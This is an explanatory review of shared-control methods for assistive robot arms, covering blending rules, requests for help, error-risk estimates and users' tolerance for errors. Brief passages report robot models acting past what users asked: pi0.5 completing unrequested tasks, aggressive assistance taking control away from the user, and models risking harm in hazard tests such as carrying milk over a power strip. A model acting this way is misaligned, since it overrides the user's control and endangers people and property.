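In CASPER, the user steers the robot while a model works in the background. The model uses the camera image to list plausible pairs of a skill and an object, such as picking up a jar or pouring into a pot, then picks the pair that best fits the user's recent movements. CASPER runs this step several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. If the user accepts by pressing a key, the robot carries out the skill by itself and then returns control to the user.

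Thirteen people without disabilities used CASPER to control a mobile robot in three multi-step household tasks. They succeeded in 88.9% of attempts and took 219 seconds on average, compared with 76.4% and 256 seconds in full teleoperation. Success rates were only 40.3% and 45.0% with two older methods, which inferred the target from distance or from past movement. In a separate test of the guesses alone, CASPER chose the pan as the place to pour pasta, while the older methods could choose a box of sweetener because the gripper was moving closer to it.

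CASPER can carry out only the skills in its library, which include picking, placing, pouring, pushing doors and pressing buttons. The model might correctly infer that the user wants to dust, but the robot could not do so without a dusting skill. It might instead offer to place the duster on the shelf, and the user would have to decline. Liu and colleagues also note that CASPER does not yet support precise paths, such as a stroke around an ornament. CASPER does request confirmation, so the user can reject a wrong guess with a key press instead of struggling with the arm, as they would under continuous blending.

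Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, start from a vision-language-action model and so need no library of skills. They leave the model as it is and combine its commands with the user's. They tested three rules for the robot's share, α, while the user is steering. Under takeover, α drops to 0. Under equal blending it is 0.5. The third rule sets it from the angle θ between the two commands:

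α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

α is nearly 1 when the commands point the same way and nearly 0 when they are opposite. In the earlier shelf example, the user sweeps along the shelf at 10 centimetres per second while the robot commands the same speed towards the mug. The commands are at right angles, so α is 0.5 and the duster drifts towards the mug at 5 centimetres per second. If the user also steers away from the mug at 5 centimetres per second, the angle widens to about 117 degrees and α falls to 0.06. The duster then moves away from the mug at about 4 centimetres per second. With equal blending, the duster would still drift towards the mug at 2.5 centimetres per second after the same correction.

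Zhou and colleagues tested the rules with the π0.5 model on ten simulated tasks in which they had changed the instruction or swapped the positions of objects.

| Method | Success | Average time | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 15.0% | 30.7 s | none |
| Equal blending | 92.6% | 11.1 s | 10.8% |
| Takeover | 93.2% | 13.2 s | 11.7% |
| Angle-based blending | 97.4% | 13.0 s | 30.0% |
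| Full teleoperation | 98.8% | 46.0 s | 100% |

Takeover, which does no mixing, did about as well as equal blending, so most of the benefit seems to have come from brief human corrections, after which the model could finish the task. Full teleoperation was slow partly because the operators had trouble judging depth in the simulation.

These tasks were unfamiliar in a narrower sense than dusting. The objects or instructions had changed, but the robot still needed familiar actions such as picking up and placing objects, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model kept useful low-level skills. A model that has never learned to sweep has no sweeping skill to resume after a correction.

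All three rules also set α to 1 whenever the user stops steering. A person who paused halfway along the shelf to rest their hand would give the robot control of the duster. This default is risky with π0.5, which often completed unrequested tasks in Jang and colleagues' tests. For an unfamiliar task, keeping the arm still when the user stops steering would be safer. SAPS also closes the gripper if either the user or the model commands it, so the user can't veto an unwanted grasp.

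### Choosing what to ask of the user

The robot can choose what to request from the user instead of what to contribute itself. If it is uncertain between two paths, the user may only need to press a button, but if it cannot determine where to go, the user may need to steer. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) presents a way to calculate which kind of help to request.

REALM samples many possible future movements from the policy and measures how spread out they are. The measure is differential entropy, which is higher when the movements vary more. It then estimates how much of this uncertainty would remain after each of four kinds of input:

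- With no input, all of it remains.
- With a choice between paths, REALM sorts the sampled movements into groups and measures the spread that remains within each group.
- With a correction, the user controls the direction in which the samples vary most, and the rest of the uncertainty remains.
- With teleoperation, only the user's own small steering errors remain.

Because teleoperation would almost always win on this measure, REALM multiplies each score by a penalty factor that is lower for more demanding kinds of input:

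value = penalty factor × (highest possible uncertainty − remaining uncertainty) / (highest possible − lowest possible uncertainty)

The example below uses the penalty factors from Hagenow and Shah's user study, with invented uncertainties on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first case the robot has two clear paths, and in the second its sampled movements go in all directions.

| Input | Penalty factor | Two clear paths: remaining uncertainty | Value | No clear path: remaining uncertainty | Value |
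|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 3 | 0.70 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Choice of two paths | 0.954 | 0.5 | **0.91** | 5 | 0.48 |
| Correction | 0.885 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Teleoperation | 0.862 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | **0.86** |

The robot would ask for a choice in the first case and for teleoperation in the second.

Ten people tried REALM on a table-top task. The robot had to pick up a key-shaped part, fit it into a holder and drop it in a red or blue bin. The robot had no camera, so only the person could see where the part lay, how the holder was turned and which bin was correct. Coloured lights on the arm showed which input the robot needed. The comparison system requested teleoperation whenever its sampled movements varied too much.

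All ten participants completed the task with both systems. REALM took significantly less time and input, and having several kinds of input did not significantly increase the workload. Seven participants preferred REALM. The other three liked the simplicity of a single mode and the greater control.

REALM works only if the robot is uncertain when it ought to be. Hagenow and Shah assume that variation in the policy's movements generally signals a need for help, and they suggest that future versions might let people take over from a robot that is mistakenly confident. At the shelf, the policy may be confident that it should grasp the mug, and REALM would then not request help. The agent that ran confidently past the coin in Trinh and colleagues' study had the same problem. REALM therefore needs a separate detector to flag dusting as unfamiliar. REALM is more useful for the familiar steps, for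 example when the robot is uncertain which of two brushes the user wants.

### How strong the help should be

Most of these methods don't specify how strongly the robot should assist. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this in their 2012 study, in which eight students steered a robot called HERB to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. A tracking system followed each student's arm movements, and the robot combined them with its own command.

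The experiment varied the difficulty of the task, the robot's policy, and the kind of help. The task was easy or hard, depending on where the target stood. The policy was either right, heading for the target, or wrong, heading for whichever object was closest to the user's position, which at first was not the target. The help was either timid or aggressive. Timid help increased with the robot's confidence, up to a limit that kept the robot from taking control from the user. With aggressive help, the robot took control as soon as its confidence passed a minimum. Every student tried both kinds of help on all four combinations of task and policy.

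Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and a wrong policy added 30.1 seconds. Overall, tasks took 19.4 seconds longer with aggressive help than with timid help, but this difference depended on whether the policy was right.

| Task and policy | Time | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, right | About the same | Divided |
| Hard, right | Aggressive faster for every student | Aggressive, for every student |
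| Easy, wrong | Timid faster | Timid |
| Hard, wrong | Timid faster | Timid |

The experimenters made the policy wrong in half of the trials, so the 19.4 seconds is not a general measure of how much time aggressive help adds. Aggressive help would have looked better with a robot that was right more often.

When the policy was right, the robot could contribute more on hard tasks, because people are slow at placing the hand accurately and timid help left more of that work to them. Some students strongly preferred aggressive help for its precision, even when it saved them little time. On easy tasks the robot had less to contribute, and some students preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Difficulty could also explain why two earlier studies disagreed about strong help, because Dragan and Srinivasa noted that the tasks in one were harder than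 in the other. Javdani and colleagues' later results fit the same pattern, since their participants tended to prefer the less active system for simple grasping and the more active one for feeding.

Aggressive help did most damage when the policy was wrong, partly because of how the robot measured its confidence:

confidence = 1 − (distance to the policy's target / cut-off distance), or 0 beyond the cut-off

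Confidence therefore rose as the user approached the object the robot had predicted as the target, even if the user was only passing it on the way to something else. Aggressive help then took control just when the user needed to keep going. At the shelf, with a cut-off of 30 centimetres, a duster passing 6 centimetres from the mug would give a confidence of 0.8. If the robot used that number as its share of control, the user would have to push back about nine times as fast to keep the duster on its line as with timid help capped at 0.3.

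Students also said that they did not trust the aggressive mode once they had seen it make errors, and that they could not tell from the robot's movement whether it was right. A strong but mistaken attempt at dusting could therefore make the user less willing to accept help with picking up the duster, which the robot does well.

The results favour weak help for an unfamiliar task and strong help for the hard parts of a familiar one, but eight students are a small sample on which to base a rule. The direction of the main effects is fairly clear, since whether the robot was right or wrong and whether its help was timid or aggressive both made a statistically significant difference. The size of these effects is much less certain. The study did not firmly establish that the value of strong help depends on difficulty and correctness together (p = 0.11), though Dragan and Srinivasa thought more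 participants would strengthen this result. They also compared only two settings of the robot's help, so the best one may lie between them. None of the tasks involved a movement the robot had never learned, and many people who need an assistive robot cannot control one by moving their own arm.

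## Estimating how likely an error is and what it would cost

Strong help did the most damage when the robot was wrong, so a robot facing an unfamiliar task needs to estimate how often it will be wrong and what a mistake would do. The user can fix a missed patch of dust with one more stroke but can't replace a broken heirloom.

### Where an estimate of likelihood can come from

The easiest way to estimate the chance of an error is to use the robot's own confidence, which shared-control software often computes anyway. But this number usually measures whether the help fits the user's goal, not whether the arm can carry out the movement. A robot could assign a 90% probability to the user wanting to dust behind the vase, yet have no evidence that it can get the duster there. On a new task, the number can be wrong even about the goal, as it was when the duster was only passing the mug.

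Some robots estimate their chance of success directly, which roboticists call proficiency self-assessment. Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015), by Satyandra Gupta, describes an early example, RoboSAM, which picks parts out of mixed bins. If RoboSAM is unsure whether it can pick up a part, it calls a remote operator, who could help with only the difficult step, such as finding a grasp, and leave the rest to the robot. Gupta argues that help before a failure usually costs far less than recovery afterwards, but he doesn't report how often RoboSAM's estimates were right. RoboSAM also had a narrow job, and a robot asked to dust for the first time has no earlier attempts from which to estimate its chances.

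A record on similar tasks doesn't depend on the robot's opinion of itself. Suppose the developers once let the arm wipe a tray, the nearest thing to dusting it has done, and it succeeded in three of five trials. The observed rate is 60%, but five trials can't distinguish a good robot from a lucky one. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates p that fit the result reasonably well. It contains every p for which:

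|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / number of trials)

For three successes in five, the lowest such value is about 23%. It differs from the observed rate by 0.37, which equals the right-hand side, 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 5). The highest value is about 88%. The robot's failure rate might therefore be anywhere from about one in eight to about three in four.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
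|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |

More trials narrow the interval, but it still applies only to the tray. It doesn't account for the difference between a tray and a shelf, which can matter far more than the number of trials. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), the vision-language-action model π0.5 controlled a real robot in four plain pick-and-place tasks, with five trials each, and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials (Wilson interval 76% to 99%). In four other tasks, the robot had to work out which object was meant, for example by inferring that the object that controls a cursor is the mouse. π0.5 failed all 20 of those trials, although it had put the same mouse on a plate five times out of five. Two other systems succeeded in 90% and 100%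 of trials on these tasks, so the objects were not too hard to handle.

The most direct evidence comes from a cautious trial of the new task. The user could clear one end of the shelf, stand a paperback where the vase would be, and let the arm make a few slow strokes. This tests dusting itself, but there are no earlier dusting attempts to count, and a few strokes can't rule out a rare accident. After ten strokes without a knock, the Wilson interval for the chance of a knock still extends to 28% per stroke. The precautions also make the trial less informative, because a slow stroke past a paperback may go well where a faster one past a tall vase would not.

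### Success rates in new homes and on new tasks

Published success rates could serve as a starting point if what was new in the test is also what is new at the shelf, though often it isn't. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, and only a completed task counted. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A comparison model that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour managed 9%. The robots had practised these chores elsewhere, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, so only the homes were new to them.

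Sunday, another robot company, claims 99.1% success at one heavily practised skill, folding laundry in unfamiliar places. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) adds that the robot is still learning to vacuum and put away toys, and that neither skill meets the company's own standard of reliability. Generalist's *GEN-1* claims an average of 99% success on simple tasks after an hour of robot data for each. These are all company figures. They suggest that a little training on dusting could help a great deal, but they don't show how well a robot would dust without it.

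Tests on new tasks give much less consistent results. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, steered a simulated arm through ten tasks such as stacking blocks in order. It succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, compared with 18 of 50 for π0.5, and neither had any training data for the tasks. But *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports an average of only 22.5% for Astra on RoboDojo, a different set of simulated tasks, though this was still about three percentage points above the best public policy. Astra succeeded in 60% of trials on the push_T task, where no public policy reached 1%, and in none on make_kong, where the best policy reached 90%.

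| System and test | What was new | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's robot, folding laundry | Homes and garments | 99.1% |
| Helix 2.5, three chores | Homes and objects | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten simulated tasks | Tasks | 98% |
| π0.5, the same ten tasks | Tasks | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra, RoboDojo | Tasks | 22.5% |

The same model can score 98% or 22.5% depending on the tasks, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for dusting. Failures in simulation also cause no damage, so simulated tests don't measure how much damage a real failure would do.

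Performance usually falls as the task moves further from training. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), every method did best on single-skill tasks, worse on skill combinations seen in training, and worst on combinations absent from training. *X2Real* (2026) kept the tasks the same and varied the conditions, and the success rate of its developers' own model fell from 53.9% to 34.3%.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), from the company Physical Intelligence, reports a more optimistic result. It acknowledges that earlier vision-language-action models could not solve new tasks, but claims that its model can combine known skills in new ways. The model folded a T-shirt on a robot that had never been trained on laundry, and did about as well as expert operators steering that robot on their first attempts. This comparison is close to the choice at the shelf, but the model had learned to fold laundry on other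 robots, and a person who uses an assistive arm every day is no longer on a first attempt.

Success rates also don't show how the robot fails. In *RoboLab* (2026), π0.5 completed only 13.5% of complex tasks but earned 0.44 out of 1 in partial credit, so it often got partway. A robot that stops halfway through dusting the shelf might only leave one end dusty, but stopping is riskier if it is holding the vase.

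### What a change of clothes or body shape does

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 10,000 demonstrations in which a person and a two-armed robot shared a workspace. They fine-tuned π0.5 on six of the tasks, including dusting, with about 200 demonstrations per task, and ran 20 trials of each.

In the shelf task, the person hands the robot a duster and lifts the objects off one tier. The robot dusts paper confetti off that tier, does the same with the other tier, and returns the duster. A trial succeeded only if the robot did every step properly, at the right moment and without hitting the person or anything they were holding. π0.5 succeeded in 45% of trials (Wilson interval 26% to 66%). When Song and colleagues first trained it on 41 other tasks from their collection, it reached 60% with only 100 dusting demonstrations.

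The tested robot trained on about 200 examples and had a helper who moved the ornaments out of the way, yet it still failed more than half the time. A robot that has never trained on dusting would probably fail at least as often. In tasks of this kind, the tested robot was especially prone to starting a step before the person had finished theirs. At home, a robot that did this could sweep a tier while the clock was still on it.

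Song and colleagues then changed only the operator, who wore colours that never appeared in training in one set of trials and was replaced by people with different builds in another. Average success across the six tasks fell from 75.8% to 65.0% with new clothing and to 64.2% with new body shapes. They call this a modest drop, which is fair for the success rate, but the failure rate rose by nearly half, from 24.2% to 35.0% and 35.8%. With 120 trials in each condition, chance alone could produce a difference of about 11 points, so the true effect may be much smaller or about twice as large.

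Most of the extra failures were mistakes in handling objects. The robot kept out of people's way about as well as before, but it misread pointing gestures more often when the body shape was new. The body shapes ranged from a slim person of 162 centimetres to a heavy one of 170 centimetres. A user in a wheelchair would probably differ more from what the robot was trained on than any of these, which would add to any drop in performance caused by the new task.

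### What could go wrong at the shelf

A success rate treats a missed corner and a smashed vase as the same failure, so the cost of an error needs its own estimate. For the shelf, the user and the robot could work through four steps:

1. List everything the arm or duster could hit, including things beside the planned path, such as the mug that the duster drifted towards in the earlier example.
2. Decide whether each item can fall, and whether anyone could repair or replace it. A paperback goes back on the shelf and a mug costs a few pounds, but only the user knows that the vase belonged to her grandmother.
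3. Check who is nearby and what lies below. A wheelchair user with an arm fixed to the chair sits within its reach, so a heavy ornament could land in her lap.
4. Work out whether the arm can stop before it reaches the item.

The last step takes a short calculation:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

Suppose the duster is moving at 10 centimetres per second towards a mug 6 centimetres away, and the arm can slow down by 50 centimetres per second every second. If a sensor triggers the stop after 0.1 seconds, the duster travels another 1 + 1 = 2 centimetres and stops short of the mug. If the user has to notice the problem and press a button, which might take 1.5 seconds, the duster travels 15 + 1 = 16 centimetres and hits the mug. When α is 0.3, the duster drifts at only 3 centimetres per second, and the same button press would stop it in under 5 centimetres.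 Weak help therefore gives a user with slow hand movements a chance to prevent the accident.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that a robot can follow a collision-free path and still cause harm, for example by putting an electronic device in water. They gave six general-purpose models control of robot arms in tasks with a built-in hazard, such as moving a drink when a laptop is on the route. Without added safeguards, the models caused or risked harm in 9% to 77% of runs.

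These figures are not accident rates for ordinary chores, because Zhu and colleagues chose hazardous tasks and counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The figures from physical robots, including the 77%, also come from only 13 runs per model. Still, the results show that a high success rate doesn't guarantee safety. GPT-6 Astra had a 98% success rate on the ten ordinary tasks but caused or risked harm in 11% of the simulated hazardous ones. In one physical run, it carried a cup of milk over a power strip on the way to the correct basket.

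Zhu and colleagues also check opening the gripper and pouring separately, because these steps may be impossible to undo. At the shelf, a robot that has lifted the vase can hold it still while the user decides what to do, but it can't undo letting go of the vase over the edge. It therefore makes sense to require more certainty before the gripper opens than before the arm starts to move.

### Rules the robot must keep and rules it may bend

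Some errors are so serious that the robot should prevent them no matter how likely the help is to succeed. In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) present E2-CARE, a system for robots that feed, bathe and groom people or prepare their meals. The robot must always obey hard constraints, such as keeping a minimum distance from a person, but when necessary it may set aside soft constraints, which are preferences such as not blocking the user's view of the television.

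E2-CARE turns each rule into a number, h, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. For a vase that the duster must not approach within 5 centimetres, h is the distance to the vase minus 5. The controller then limits how fast h may fall:

speed towards the vase ≤ k × h

Suppose k is 1 per second. At 15 centimetres from the vase, h is 10, and the duster may approach at up to 10 centimetres per second. At 7 centimetres the limit is 2 centimetres per second, and at 5 centimetres it is zero. The controller picks whichever movement within all the hard limits is closest to the one the robot originally planned. Soft constraints have the same form, but the robot can exceed them at a penalty that grows with the square of the excess.

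For dusting, the minimum distances from the user's face and from the heirloom vase would be hard constraints. Dusting right up to the foot of the vase would be a soft one, so the robot would leave a ring of dust there when the two conflict. In E2-CARE, developers set the hard constraints in advance, and a language model proposes soft ones from the scene and the user's stated preferences. In simulated tests, the system missed between 5% and 11% of the constraints that human annotators considered valid. Because the vase is irreplaceable, the user should be able to declare it off limits herself instead of relying on the model's proposals.

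Wu and colleagues tested E2-CARE in 130 simulated homes, 30 with equipment such as hospital beds. The robot satisfied all hard and soft constraints from 66% of the time, when bathing a person in bed, to 96% of the time, when feeding someone in front of the television. Five people per scenario then tried it on real robots for social dining and cooking. They generally rated it as safe, but all were aged 20 to 26. The real robots also made an emergency stop whenever the measured force exceeded a set limit.

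The protection depends on what the robot perceives, so the robot leaves no gap around a glass vase that its cameras miss. Like CASPER, E2-CARE can carry out only the skills in its library, so it could not dust by itself. But because the controller only adjusts movements proposed by something else, a developer could in principle feed it the user's joystick commands. The user would then do the dusting while the robot kept the duster away from the vase. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

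### What it costs when the robot doesn't help

In full teleoperation, the robot adds no errors of its own, but the user still makes some. Liu and colleagues' participants failed in almost a quarter of attempts when they steered without help. The relevant number is therefore how much the robot's help changes the error rate. If the user would knock something over on one shelf in 20 alone and on one in 10 with help, the help adds one accident per 20 shelves. Help that steadies a shaking hand might even reduce the total.

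Steering also takes time and effort. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, full teleoperation took more than three times as long as angle-based blending, and those tasks were short. Dusting a shelf with a dozen ornaments takes much longer, and a user who has to switch control modes for every lift may be tired by the halfway point. Her steering is then likely to get worse for the remaining ornaments.

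She might also give up, or never start. Ajaykumar and Huang (2023), in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, interviewed 11 people aged 67 to 94 in their own homes. Participants named dusting among the chores they found difficult, and balance problems made high places hard to reach. They used grabber tools or hired cleaners, and some avoided dusting altogether. They regarded living with more dust as a lower quality of life, which an estimate would leave out if it treated a dusty shelf as harmless.

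We can't estimate the size of that loss from the interviews. Most participants had only mild physical impairments, and none was choosing between a joystick and a robot that might break something. A person who can't reach the shelf may value a clean one more, or may have stopped minding the dust years ago. Some of Ajaykumar and Huang's participants also wanted a say in what a robot did and when. One of them already had to clear things out of the way before her robot vacuum could run. If the user has to move every ornament before the arm can dust safely, that work is a drawback of accepting help.

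## Finding out how much error the user will accept

A good estimate of the risk isn't enough to decide whether the robot should dust, because users differ in what help they will accept. Given the same shelf and the same one-in-ten chance of a knock, one user might accept the help and another might refuse it. Their choices may depend on more than how much they mind a breakage. A user may refuse help that almost never fails because she wants to do her own dusting, while another may accept clumsy help because steering exhausts him.

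### Two reasons behind one answer

Tolerance for error is how much risk of error the user accepts in return for less effort. The choice between partial help and full teleoperation also depends on the user's sense of agency, which *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) defines as the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. Help can weaken this feeling even when the arm makes no errors, because the arm no longer does only what the user commands.

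A developer could separate the two by asking about the same help at several error rates. For example, the developer could ask three users whether they would let the robot sweep if it knocked something over on 0, 1, 2 or 4 of every 20 shelves.

| User | None | 1 in 20 | 2 in 20 | 4 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | No | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

User A's limit is between 5% and 10%. User B turns down even perfect help, so we can tell from her answers that she wants to steer, but not how much she minds breakages. User C accepts a knock on every fifth shelf, perhaps because he owns nothing fragile or because steering hurts his hand. Asking him what he would choose if steering took no effort could show which. Real users' answers would be less clear, and the main studies of how much autonomy people want don't clearly separate the two motives.

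### How many failed bites people would accept

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm fed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. In the low-autonomy version, the participant chose how the fork should enter the fruit, when it should approach and at what angle it should reach the mouth. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of these decisions itself. Participants tried each of those three versions with and without a deliberate error, from which the robot recovered without help.

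Participants also said how many errors they would tolerate during a meal in return for more autonomy. On average, they would accept a robot that failed to pick up the food about 30% of the time and made errors bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. Nobody noticed the third kind of error, a five-second delay before the fork approached.

These figures are high, but the errors had minor consequences. If the fork missed a strawberry, the robot could try again, and an operator sat nearby, ready to stop the arm. The equivalent error in dusting the shelf is missing a patch of dust, and a user who accepts that 30% of the time may still accept almost no risk to the vase. With ten participants, the difference between 30% and 25% is too small to draw much from.

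Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no statistically significant preference between levels of autonomy, but participants tended to prefer the low-autonomy version to the partly autonomous ones. One likely reason is that partial autonomy didn't reduce the effort they reported, so they gained little by giving up a decision. The researchers had also tuned the system so that the participants' own choices always worked. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor. They also tended to prefer low autonomy to partial autonomy with errors, but not significantly.

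Low autonomy in this study was far from full teleoperation, since the robot still made every movement. One participant, who had a robot arm with no autonomous features, estimated that steering it to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes, while the study's trials averaged a minute and a half.

Some comments show the two motives more clearly than the ratings do. One man with a severe spinal injury wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another preferred the robot to do most things autonomously but wanted it to ask him how to proceed after a failure. Neither could express these preferences by choosing a single level of autonomy.

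### When people want to steer a household robot

Yang and colleagues asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. One acted by itself, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was steered remotely by a professional, and one was steered by the user. Participants rated their sense of agency with each robot on a five-point scale.

Yang and colleagues fitted a model to the ratings. It starts at 3.4 for the robot the user steers, then subtracts 0.9 if the robot acts autonomously and 2.0 if a third party programs or operates it. If both are true, it adds back 1.0.

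| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| User steers it | 3.4 |
| Acts by itself after the user teaches it | 2.5 |
| Acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| Professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

By this measure, a user would feel no more in control with a remote expert of the kind 1X offers than with a fully autonomous robot. If the user trusts the expert, the predicted sense of control rises to 2.6.

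Participants then ranked the four robots for different chores. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred the two autonomous robots. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves, and they ranked the fully autonomous robot last.

Risk may not fully explain these preferences. For feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother, people again most often gave first place to the robot they steered. Some said a human player would make the mother feel less lonely, which has little to do with the robot's error rate. Even for low-risk chores, attachment mattered to one participant, who would not trust a stranger with the plants unless the stranger was "a plant person". A user might treat dusting a shelf of paperbacks like fetching the mail but want to dust her late husband's model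 ships herself, however good the robot is.

All the participants were under 35. None of them used a robot in the study, so steering took them no effort, although a few ranked it lower because they doubted they could do it well. Someone who has to dust for an hour with a wheelchair joystick might rank the robots quite differently.

### What people do with a dial

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave 24 people a joystick to steer a robot arm and a dial to set α, the robot's share of control. Each person made eight recorded attempts to grasp either a tall bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The dial started at 0.5 each time, and participants could turn it whenever they liked.

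In 53.6% of the 192 attempts, the average setting was at or near 0.5. It was around 1 in 20.3% of attempts and exactly 0 in 4.7%. This could mean that people like an even split, but in two-thirds of the attempts they never moved the dial. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that its starting position may have biased the result, and suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention.

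In a separate test with fixed settings, participants' sense of agency fell as α rose. The arm's path also became shorter and more direct, so people tended to feel most in control when the arm performed worst. In some attempts, the path was nearly direct and the participant's sense of agency was still above neutral, which suggests that a middle setting can work. Most participants could detect a difference in α of 0.2 but not 0.1, so a robot could make small adjustments without most users noticing.

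The dial can't measure how much error a user will accept, because the robot had the correct target and moved straight toward it. The arm also moved only while the user pushed the joystick, so even a participant who set α to 1 could stop it by letting go. A user who chose 0.8 here might well choose 0.2 for a robot that misclassifies dusting as grasping.

The task covered only movement in straight directions, without rotation. *Uncovering People's Preferences for Robot Autonomy in Assistive Teleoperation*, an earlier plan by Collier and Admoni, predicted that people would want more help with rotations and with fine movements in difficult tasks. If so, a user might want little help along the bare part of the shelf and much more when turning the duster beside the vase.

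### Why the studies disagree

"More autonomy" can change the user's effort, her control and the number of errors, and each study changed a different mixture of these.

| Study | Participants | Least autonomous option | Robot's errors | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 10 people with mobility impairments, 8 more online | Choosing each step while the robot moves | Deliberate and harmless | None clear |
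| Yang and colleagues | 21 people aged 18 to 34 | Steering, in imagination | Imagined | Autonomy for simple chores, steering for risky or personal ones |
| Collier and colleagues | 24 people, mostly under 31 | Steering with a joystick | None deliberate | Mostly the middle setting |

Differences in how much effort autonomy saves probably explain much of the disagreement. Someone who needs 45 minutes to eat a piece of fruit gains far more from autonomy than a student who needs a few seconds longer to grasp a bottle. Javdani and colleagues' participants also liked the more active system better when the task became harder.

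But effort alone doesn't explain which kind of help users prefer. Collier and colleagues describe an older three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which full autonomy took significantly less effort than manual control, but manual control had the higher average satisfaction score at the end. They also cite a study in which people who could customise the robot's help chose settings that performed worse than the best one they had tried. A developer who assumes that everyone wants the fastest or easiest option will therefore misjudge some users, including some disabled users.

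### What to tell the user before she chooses

A user has to know about a risk before she can weigh it. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people without robotics training use four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its estimate of how it might fail, its success rate on a similar task, and a description of how it failed there.

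The study recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant judged 16 real robot tasks, such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator, with a different combination of the four kinds of information each time. Participants then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random according to the robot's real success rate.

| Information | Participants who found it useful |
|---|---|
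| Success rate on a similar task | 84% |
| Estimated success rate | 79% |
| Past failure on a similar task | 71% |
| Estimated failure | 63% |

People may find information useful and still predict poorly with it. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of trials, so someone who always predicted success would have been right slightly more often. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral answer as predicting failure. The estimated success rates were also actual test results, which a robot wouldn't have for an unfamiliar task.

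High success rates made people more comfortable with the robot, but descriptions of failures did not. A company that wanted users to feel comfortable might leave out the failures, although users need that information to decide, for example, whether to move a vase before the robot starts. In a follow-up study, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. One worried about a can landing on a ceramic floor, and another asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone.

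Nineteen of the online participants also said that the value of a robot's record on another task depended on how similar the tasks were. For the shelf, an honest message might read: "This robot has never dusted. It wiped a tray successfully in three of five tries. It may push small objects over, and it can't catch them." The user should also know how to stop the arm, how quickly it would stop, and how long the job would take if she steered. She needs that last figure to judge whether the time saved is worth the risk.

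### Asking, setting rules and learning from answers

The robot could ask the user every time. Her answer would reflect today's ornaments and how tired she is, but each question takes effort, especially if she answers by sipping and puffing on a tube. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants disliked going through a meal "step by step" for much the same reason. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) focused on this burden and let people answer by speech, text or another accessible method. The questions covered the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it should notify them. A hidden operator controlled the robot's arm to keep its performance consistent, so the study measured preferences when the technology works, not tolerance for its failures.

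The user only has to choose standing settings once. They could mark the vase as off limits and allow the robot to try anything on the paperback shelf. This is probably the best method for a few precious objects, but it doesn't scale to a whole household. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five people aged 65 to 85, covering 74 to 85 household tasks with each. Expressing their preferences would have taken an average of 76.5 explicit rules for every 100 situations. Copying one person's rules for another wouldn't have worked well, because agreement between participants was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

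Patel and Chernova's system, TAACo, instead learns from a few past answers. It describes a chore by its action, the wider activity, the objects and the location. One of their examples is dusting a mantelpiece with a porcelain jar and a photo frame on it. TAACo then makes a prediction in two steps:

1. A language model scores each part of the description on concepts such as how fragile an object is or how mundane a task is.
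2. A small neural network, trained only on this user's answers, uses the scores to predict whether the robot should do the task now, do it later, remind the user or leave it alone.

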